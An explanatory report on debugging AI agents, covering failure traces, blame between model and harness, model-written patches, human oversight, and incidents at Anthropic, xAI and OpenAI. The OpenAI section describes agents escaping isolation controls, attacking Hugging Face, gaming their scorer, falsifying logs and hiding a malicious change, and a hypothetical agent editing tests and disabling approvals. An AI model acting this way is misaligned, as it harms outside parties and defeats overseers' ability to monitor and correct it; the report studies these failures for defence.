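She can read a trace, the record of everything the model received and returned in one run, including tool requests and their results. Researchers also call it a trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares it to the execution traces that programmers inspect in ordinary debugging. According to *TrajAudit* (2026), coding agents' traces often have between 20 and more than 100 steps, with over 5,000 characters per step on average, so a trace of 100 steps is about as long as a novel. A trace also shows only the model's inputs and outputs, and any reasons the model gave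 may not match the calculation behind its choice.

With a trace, the programmer can replay the run in two ways. She can feed the recorded model replies back into the code, which tests the code without calling the model. Or she can give the model the recorded context again and see how often it makes the same choice. Both require a simulated payment service, so that the tests don't make real payments.

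Reproducing a failure now takes repeated runs. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so if the model makes a mistake in 2% of runs, the programmer needs about 150 runs to be fairly sure of seeing it. After a fix, the programmer needs about 150 runs without the mistake to confirm that the rate has fallen below 2%. The regression test also changes, from requiring a single run to pass to limiting how often the failure may occur.

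To isolate the cause, the programmer changes one component at a time and keeps the others fixed. OpenAI traced the goblins in a similar way, by comparing answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. Researchers also use such swaps to compare the scores of whole systems, but here she applies them to a single failure.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose the shop's agent refunds $48 to the customer with the cracked kettle, and then does it again. Neither payment breaks a rule in the code. Each is no more than the price of the kettle, and together they come to $96, which is below the $200 limit. There are at least four possible causes:

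| Cause | What happened | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choice | The customer wrote that the money had not arrived yet, and the model paid again | Two refund requests from the model, the second after a clear record of the first payment |
| An ambiguous tool description | The description of `issue_refund` says "submits a refund", and the model made a second call to complete it | Two refund requests from the model, close together |
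| A retry in the code | The payment service paid but answered too late, so the code sent the payment again under a new number | One refund request from the model and two payments |
| Stale memory | A note from Monday still said "refund due" when the customer wrote again on Friday | Two refund requests from the model, the second after the outdated note |

The programmer first counts the model's refund requests. If there is only one, the code made the second payment. She confirms this by replaying the model's recorded replies with a simulated payment service that pays and then doesn't respond. If the code's retry caused the second payment, the code will pay twice in every replay.

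If the model made two requests, the trace alone may not settle the matter. An outdated note in the context doesn't prove that the note caused the second refund, since the model might have paid again without it. The programmer therefore takes the context from just before the second request and has the model continue from there 200 times. Then she repeats the test with one change at a time. The results might look like this, with each figure showing how many of the 200 runs produced a second refund:

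| What she changes | Result if memory is the cause | Result if the description is the cause | Result if the model errs regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Corrects the memory note | 1 | 58 | 61 |
| Rewrites the tool description | 57 | 2 | 59 |
| Uses a different model | 59 | 12 | 3 |

A result of 60 typically varies by about six runs by chance, so the differences between 57 and 61 are within the range expected from chance. The drops to 12 or below are far too large to be chance.

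In the third column, either a clearer description or a different model prevents most of the second refunds. The failure needed both an ambiguous description and a model that misread it, so it had no single cause. The shop would probably rewrite the description, because that takes five minutes and changing the model would mean testing everything again.

The method works less well for rare mistakes. If the model issues a second refund in only one out of 500 runs from this context, there is a 67% chance that 200 runs will show none.

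The shop can prevent most double payments before it knows the cause. The code can use the same refund number for every retry, so that the payment service ignores the repeat. It can also block a second request from the model by refusing any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above the price paid. The shop would still want to find the cause, because an agent with a stale note might keep promising customers money they had already received.

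### Studies that assign blame

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in agent failures in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*. They collected about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents, including bug reports, code changes and release notes. A language model sorted the records, and people checked samples of its work. About 45% of the records concerned the harness. Nearly every agent had flaws in its tools, its logging, and the code that controls retries and stopping.

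Developers of these agents mostly can't retrain the models they use, so a record of their work will naturally be about the code they can change. The 45% therefore doesn't mean that the harness causes 45% of failures.

Chen and colleagues also built HarnessFix, a system of four language-model agents that diagnoses failed runs and repairs the harness. One of their examples shows how difficult it can be to assign blame. An agent had to request $54 through a payment app but left out the recipient's email address, which the app's documentation listed as required. The harness caught the resulting error, reported success, and let the agent declare the task complete. HarnessFix attributed the failure to the harness for hiding the error and accepting the task as finished. Repairing the harness is sensible, though the model made the first mistake.

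HarnessFix works backwards from the failure, following links that show which earlier information each step used and which code controlled it. To test its diagnoses, three annotators labelled 80 failed runs with the responsible step, the cause and the part of the harness to repair. A model given only the raw trace chose the same step as the annotators in 55% of cases, compared with 85% when it was given the links. But the 80 runs were all harness failures, and HarnessFix assigns every failure to at least one part of the harness, so these figures can't show how often the agent's model is at fault. The prompt in *Co-Harness* (2026) lists six causes for the diagnosing model to choose from, only one of which is an error by the agent itself.

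*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) suggests that the cause is often the model rather than the harness. Two experts labelled 200 runs in which leading models had failed at hard tasks, and another model extended the labels to 6,028 runs on 45 benchmarks. Each of three models ran in its own company's harness and in a second harness called Terminus-2. The main failures in both harnesses were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests. This is strong evidence that the models lacked the ability to do many of these tasks. But the researchers had chosen hard tasks, and the harness might cause a larger share of failures on easy ones. In *It's Not the Capability* (2026), for example, 25 of 26 failures by two capable models in more demanding harnesses were violations of the required output format.

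The labels themselves are uncertain too. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. If two raters agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The two experts in the Harbor study reached a kappa of 0.66, and the model that extended their work reached 0.51 against the reference labels. *AgentRx* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 for people who identified the critical step and the cause in 170 failed runs.

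Raters may also agree more easily on what kind of step went wrong than on why. For *Repair or Resample* (2026), three people with software-engineering backgrounds read whole traces of failures in multi-agent systems. Their kappa was 0.81 for the type of step and 0.62 for the main category of failure. All three chose exactly the same step in 74% of cases.

To avoid human judgement, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four models with four harnesses on six benchmarks. Including some further set-ups for reference, they collected 52,168 runs. One of their measures is the share of runs that end normally and leave a result the benchmark can score, correct or not. They then calculated how far each model-harness pair departs from what would be expected from the averages.

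Suppose model A finishes properly in 90% of runs in harness X and 70% in harness Y, while model B finishes properly in 80% of runs in both. A's average is 80%, Y's average is 75%, and the overall average is 80%. If the effects of model and harness simply added up, A would finish 80 + 75 − 80 = 75% of its runs in Y. It finishes only 70%, and the 5-point difference comes from the combination of A and Y rather than from either one in general.

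Zhang and colleagues found that a pair of components that worked unusually well on one benchmark could work unusually badly on another. Their method can't identify which component caused a particular failure, but the finding explains why there may be no general answer.

A bug report for CrewAI, a library for building agents, describes an agent that retrieved ten thousand database records when the user had asked for one. The harness added them all to the context, which exceeded the model's limit, and the agent crashed. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) uses cases like this to argue that the model's behaviour alone doesn't explain such bugs, because another harness might have handled the same request without crashing.

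For a company, sorting causes by who should fix them is often more useful. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) does this, assigning infrastructure problems to operations staff, model problems to machine-learning engineers, and problems with instructions or control flow to the agent's developers.

### Anthropic's server bugs in 2025

Two public investigations by Anthropic show how hard it is to apply these methods to a large product. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. In September, the company responded directly to users' accusations in a status notice (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) states that the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributes the complaints to three bugs in the software that runs the models.

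The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

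A second bug, introduced on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

An old workaround had hidden the third bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added code to compensate. Engineers later traced the problem to calculations that ran at different levels of numerical precision and could give different answers about which token was most probable. In late August they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

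This last bug was very difficult to reproduce. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate search with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty token might not change the final score. The evaluations were also noisy. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the score on an evaluation made of single requests would have dropped by only 0.8 points at first. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change.

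### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Half a year later, users complained about Claude Code. This time the direct route to the models, Anthropic's API, was working normally, which pointed to the product around them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, identifies three changes:

| Change | Reason for it | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Long waits made the program seem frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
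| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | Faster resumption after an hour's break | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April |
| Limits on the length of replies | Claude Opus 4.7 wrote too much | Coding quality fell | 16 to 20 April |

Only the second change contained a programming error. The code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them. Anthropic believes this bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the servers had to reprocess text that they would normally have cached.

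The error got through code reviews by people and models, as well as several kinds of automated test. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code repositories, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

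The length limit was a prompt patch for a known habit of the new model. It told Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop.

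Such a drop is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 60% to 57%, random variation would usually hide it in a test of 100 attempts with each version of the prompt. A developer would need about 2,200 independent attempts with each version for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the harness was to blame, not the models. That is right about the source of the decline, though Anthropic made one of the changes because Opus 4.7 was wordy. Anthropic is reporting on its own mistakes, and outsiders can't check most of the details.

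InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Some assumed they were doing something wrong, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), which criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the problem.

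Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality. More of its staff will also use the same version of Claude Code as customers.

### Patches that a model writes

Models can read long traces quickly, so researchers have begun to let them write the repairs too. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a harness that can call a model and some tools but contains no procedure for solving tasks. Their system runs the harness on training tasks and collects the failures, along with a record of which functions ran each time.

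A second model, the optimiser, then rewrites the harness to fix several failures together. It may change only the main function and the functions that ran during those failures, but it can also add a few new ones. It must not write answers into the code or refer to particular tasks. The system reruns the failed tasks with the new code to see which now succeed.

After a set number of successful repairs, the system tests the harness on 50 tasks that the optimiser doesn't train on. The system keeps the harness if it solves at least as many as the last accepted version did, and otherwise discards every change since that version. This check is meant to reject repairs that fix the known failures but break something else.

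Li and colleagues then tested the finished harness on another 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus requires searching a fixed collection of documents, and WebArena-Verified requires using websites. They compared the harness with an ordinary loop in which the model chooses every tool call.

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, ordinary loop | BrowseComp-Plus, grown harness | WebArena-Verified, ordinary loop | WebArena-Verified, grown harness |
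|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 49.3% | 30.0% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.0% | 39.3% | 12.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% | 29.3% | 6.7% | 45.3% |

With only 50 tasks, most of these figures are uncertain by more than ten points either way, so the gain for gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp-Plus may be partly luck. The gains for the two smaller models on WebArena-Verified are much too large for luck to explain. The grown harness also made at least 76% fewer model calls, because its code handled routine decisions that the model previously had to make again in every task.

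In a shorter experiment, the full method scored 36% on BrowseComp-Plus, and a version without the held-out check scored 22%. During training, the version without the check rose to 30% on the held-out tasks and then fell to 16%, as one would expect if later repairs damaged earlier ones. But each version was trained only once, and the final difference is seven tasks out of 50.

In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write better repairs. This "engineer", which has nine billion weights, reads a batch of another agent's failures and writes code that can set up the start of a task, add information before the agent decides, change or block an action, and respond to the result.

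The agent then repeats the whole batch, including the tasks it had already solved. The engineer's reward is the average change in the agent's score. If the agent solves six of ten tasks instead of four, the reward is 0.2, even if the patch fixed three tasks and broke one. For each batch, the engineer writes eight different patches, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The agent's own weights stay fixed.

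On three benchmarks, patches from the trained engineer raised the agent's average success rate from 44.3% to 53.6%. The agent reached at most 48.8% with patches from much larger models that lacked this training. Untrained models can write code that looks reasonable, but they don't learn from whether it works.

### Fitting patches to known failures

A repair can fix every failure in the log and still be bad. Suppose the log contains three undeserved refunds, all for worn-out jackets, and the shop's optimiser writes code that refuses every refund on a jacket. This code would prevent all three failures, but it would also refuse refunds to customers whose new jackets arrived torn.

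Harness-R1 has no held-out check to reject such a patch. Its reward depends on the same tasks that supplied the failures, and Shao and colleagues suggest adding results on unseen tasks in future. To test for the problem afterwards, they gave the engineer ten failures from each benchmark, had it write one patch, and applied that patch to the remaining 1,270 tasks. Success rose by 8.9 points on average over three attempts. In the same test, patches from Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model without the special training, lowered success by 4.3 points.

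HarnessFix uses a held-out set. It accepts a patch only if the patch reduces the intended failure without breaking too many tasks that used to work. With GPT-5 mini, its repairs raised the success rate on GAIA, a test of research questions, from 43.3% to 61.7%. Without the acceptance check, the success rate was 55.6%.

A patch can also fit one model's failures too closely. When Chen and colleagues ran four other models in the GAIA harness repaired for GPT-5 mini, each improved by 5.5 to 9.5 points. Repairing the harness for each model separately raised scores by 14.5 to 17.7 points. Some of the flaws therefore affected every model, but much of the benefit came from adapting the harness to a particular one.

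Held-out checks catch large losses better than small ones. Suppose a harness solves 40% of tasks, and a bad patch lowers this to 36%. If each version gets one independent run on 50 tasks, the patched version will score at least as well as the original about 38% of the time, and the check will accept it. If an optimiser proposes many patches, some harmful ones will pass by chance.

The check can also miss a serious fault that affects few customers. If one complaint in 200 is about a torn jacket, a random set of 50 complaints has a 78% chance of containing none, in which case the ban on jacket refunds would pass. Someone at the shop would have to add a few torn-jacket complaints to the set on purpose.

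## What human overseers can inspect and change

Human oversight here means being able to see what a system did, judge it, and stop or correct it. An employee at the online shop, for example, will eventually notice that the assistant refuses every refund on a jacket. She then has to find the rule that causes the refusals, decide whether it makes sense, and change it if it doesn't.

People can have one of these abilities without the others. If the shop keeps perfect records but can't switch the assistant off, employees can recognise a bad refund but can't prevent the next one. Employees who have an off switch but no records won't know when to use it.

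### What the scaffolding offers

| Part of the scaffolding | What an overseer can do with it | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | See that refunds above $200 need approval, and change the number | The model may not follow a rule that is only in the system prompt |
| Log | See which tools the agent used, for what amounts, and who approved them | It doesn't contain the calculation that led the model to act |
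| Permissions | Take away the refund tool and leave order lookups running | They cover only actions that go through the code |
| Approval step | Judge a refund before the money leaves | The approver sees only the facts that the code shows her |

All of this depends on accurate records. Gertler and colleagues recommend storing them where the agent can't alter them, but add that protected storage doesn't prove that the log is complete or that the logged action is the one that ran. The shop could check its log against the payment service's statement, which the agent can't edit.

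Overseers cannot see the model's reasons for an action. The log can show that the agent read the policy and then proposed $48, but not why the model treated a crack as damage. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is more useful than an explanation given afterwards because the model draws on the text to reach its answer, though the chain of thought may still omit something that influenced the result.

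### The argument for moving decisions into code

A manager can read and change the shop's $200 rule because it is in code. If the model decided which refunds need an employee's approval, she would have to study hundreds of old cases to learn the policy it follows in practice. On this argument, developers who want people to stay in control should move as many decisions as they can into code, even where the model would decide slightly better.

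The argument is sound for the refund limit, but it weakens as the code grows. Claude Code has about half a million lines. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work, and the program would have changed many times before she finished. But an overseer seldom needs to read all of it. To check the refund limit, she needs the lines that enforce it and good evidence that no other code can pay a customer. Developers can make this easier by sending every payment through one short function.

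A patch can also hide a fault that is still in the weights. If code blocks refunds on worn-out jackets, the payment records will look fine even though the model still mistakes wear for damage, and nobody will expect the same mistake when the shop starts selling shoes. The shop can detect the fault by recording what the model proposed as well as what the code paid, and by counting how often each patch changes the outcome. If a patch changes 50 refunds a week, the model still has the fault, but the shop may be able to delete a patch that has changed none for a year.

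Approvers also get tired. Suppose an employee reviews 200 refunds a day, and two of them are undeserved. Even if she makes no mistakes, she will approve 198, so she can easily fall into the habit of approving without reading. The shop could test how carefully she reads by mixing in a few invented cases that she should refuse.

Models now write some of the code, so a rule in the code may not reflect any person's decision. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then lets a new tool change files, then disables the approval step for that tool. A reviewer who saw these changes one at a time might accept each without noticing how much control they remove together. To catch this, the researchers propose comparing the recorded changes with an independent check of the settings actually in force.

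### Grok's prompt and change control

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on 14 May had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". On this account, someone changed how a widely used chatbot behaved by editing text, without retraining it.

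xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not disclose who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. Outsiders have only xAI's word for the cause, though an added instruction would explain why the bot kept returning to one subject.

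xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders read and criticise them, but they can't tell whether the published text is the text the model receives. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May was responsible.

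Programmers have long used change control for code, and the same methods work for prompts. The shop would keep every version of its system prompt, with the author and the reason for each change. A second person would approve a new version, and the shop would test it on stored complaints and try it on a small share of customers before using it for everyone. It would also keep the previous version ready to restore.

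A rule that employees must ask for a review can fail, as xAI's did, so the server should enforce it. Whenever someone approves a prompt, the shop can store its hash, a short string calculated from the text. Changing even one comma produces a different hash. Before each model call, the server calculates the current prompt's hash and stops if it differs from the approved one. An employee who controls both the prompt and this check could still get around it, so the shop should give the two jobs to different people.

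Gertler and colleagues propose similar records for the whole harness. For each important change, the record would include the old and new values, who or what requested the change, who authorised it, how long it lasted, and whether anyone reversed it. An employee who found strange replies in the morning could then list everything that had changed overnight. The researchers say Claude Code doesn't produce a dedicated record like this, though people can partly reconstruct one from its session logs and permission records. Tools from other companies need the same control, because a supplier can change a tool after the shop has checked it, and the tool will keep its permissions.

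### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had not planned to release.

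OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, and they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to find clues about how that program worked. In their written reasoning, they assumed the program would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't.

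OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, according to the company's technical report:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
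| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

In June, OpenAI's staff could see some of what the agents were doing and had the power to stop them, but misjudged how serious it was. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, which other employees had already seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

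In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### The scaffolding or the model

Engineers and researchers disagree about what the incident reveals. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar argues that it was more a systems problem than an alignment problem (one of whether the models act as their developers intend). OpenAI had deliberately used a permissive harness and system prompt to measure the models' full ability. The agents could also falsify parts of their own records. Haldar would have expected monitoring of network traffic, which he considers standard practice, and recommends examining the harness closely before blaming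 alignment.

OpenAI's later experiments support him, because the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by more than 100-fold with a production harness and system prompt. But OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. The comparison also changes both the harness and the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from limits in code and how much from an instruction to stay within bounds, which a model might ignore.

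A 100-fold reduction might also be too small for a test of this size. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and one in 20 would attack an outside system. A 100-fold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to ten. One might be enough if it could share its discoveries with the others.

*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) calls the incident the most severe example of misalignment so far, citing the agents' persistence, coordination and tampering with evidence. It also criticises OpenAI for failing to monitor its own systems for two months.

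The agents' written reasoning is strong evidence that the models' conduct was part of the problem. Their instructions limited them to a specified flaw in the target program. Some wrote that attacking an unrelated company was probably unauthorised, but did it anyway. Others found the same message board, wrote that the activity was unethical, and declined to join. OpenAI also found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded this cheating.

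The failure probably had no single cause. Stronger isolation could have protected Hugging Face from a badly behaved model, and a model that stopped when its task proved impossible would have had no reason to attack. Repairing only the isolation would leave the tendency to cheat in the weights, where it might matter again if someone ran the model with different code. Wijk and colleagues can't determine how much the isolation and the model each contributed, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that in late July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, METR had called for deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, including what drives the agents' behaviour.

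### Logs that are too long to read

The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of model calls, which OpenAI provided free.

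The model's analysis ran to more than a thousand pages and contained serious mistakes. For one chart, it left out a lot of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was reading about, and Wijk described it as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the first analysis didn't make the deception clear. A second analysis suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

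Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of the model deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule it out. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change.

About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false tool calls, where the log showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small and obvious. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring programs rely on. Haldar recommends that a separate program record each action in a log that allows additions but no changes.

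Programs can also monitor agents while they work. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. Its estimate may be optimistic, because it had used the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour. The monitors depend on models writing down what they are about to do, as many of these agents did.

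### What an evaluation covers

OpenAI had a good reason to test its models without the usual safeguards. To decide which safeguards a product needs, a company has to know what the model can do without them. But such a test doesn't show how often the finished product will misbehave, so developers need other tests as well:

| What they test | What they learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
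| The model with few safeguards | Some of the harmful things it can do | How often the product would do them |
| The model in the product's scaffolding | How the product handles the tested cases | What would happen if someone removed or got around a safeguard |
| The scaffolding with made-up model outputs | Which dangerous requests the code blocks | How often the model makes such requests |

A test with minimal scaffolding may not show everything a model can do, either. Better scaffolding can make a model much more capable, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do therefore have to remove the safeguards but keep the parts that help it work, such as memory and good tools.

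The July tests also showed that testing can itself be risky. The agents ran on computers indirectly connected to other people's systems, so the tests needed strong protection even though no customer was using the product.

An evaluation also applies only to the version the developers tested, and an agent that edits its own tools or settings can change that version during a test. Gertler and colleagues therefore want test reports to record the model and harness at the start and any important changes during the run. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a good result applies to the product they use.

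### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

EU law similarly distinguishes general-purpose AI models from the AI systems that developers build with them. A company that sells access to a language model provides the model, and a shop that connects that model to its orders and payments builds a system.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. They must also tell developers of AI systems about the model's purpose, capabilities and limits. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, such as assessing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

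The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission enforces them with fines from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Separate duties apply to AI systems, and they are strictest for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Gertler and colleagues note that developers of high-risk systems must document how the components fit together, how they tested them and which changes they have planned. The systems must also log events automatically. These duties have their own, later starting dates. A refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

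A patch can change which duties a developer has. The EU AI Act doesn't specify who is responsible for a modified model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, so the Commission has issued guidelines. Under these, a developer becomes a model provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes as the core test. The guidelines' rule of thumb is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used in the original training.

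Suppose a supplier trained a model on two trillion tokens, and the shop fine-tunes it on 10,000 complaints of 500 tokens each, or five million tokens in total. If each token takes about the same amount of computation in both cases, the shop has used about one 400,000th of the original amount, far below a third. According to Freshfields, if the shop can't find out or estimate the original figure, it should compare its own computation with a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other.

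| Patch by the shop | Does the shop become a model provider? |
|---|---|
| A sentence in the system prompt | No, because it involves no training |
| A check in the surrounding code | No, for the same reason |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Almost never |
| Fine-tuning with more than a third of the original computation | Normally yes |

In the last case, the shop would normally have to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the model has systemic risk, all the duties for such models apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

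The amount of computation used to modify a model is easy to compare with a threshold, but it doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. Arif and colleagues greatly reduced the toxic output of a seven-billion-weight model by training only about 200,000 numbers. A developer could make a model less safe with a similarly small change and stay below the threshold.

For most developers, then, a patch is part of the AI system, and they are responsible for it. The supplier has to keep its documentation up to date but won't know that the shop's prompt contains a sentence about worn-out jackets.
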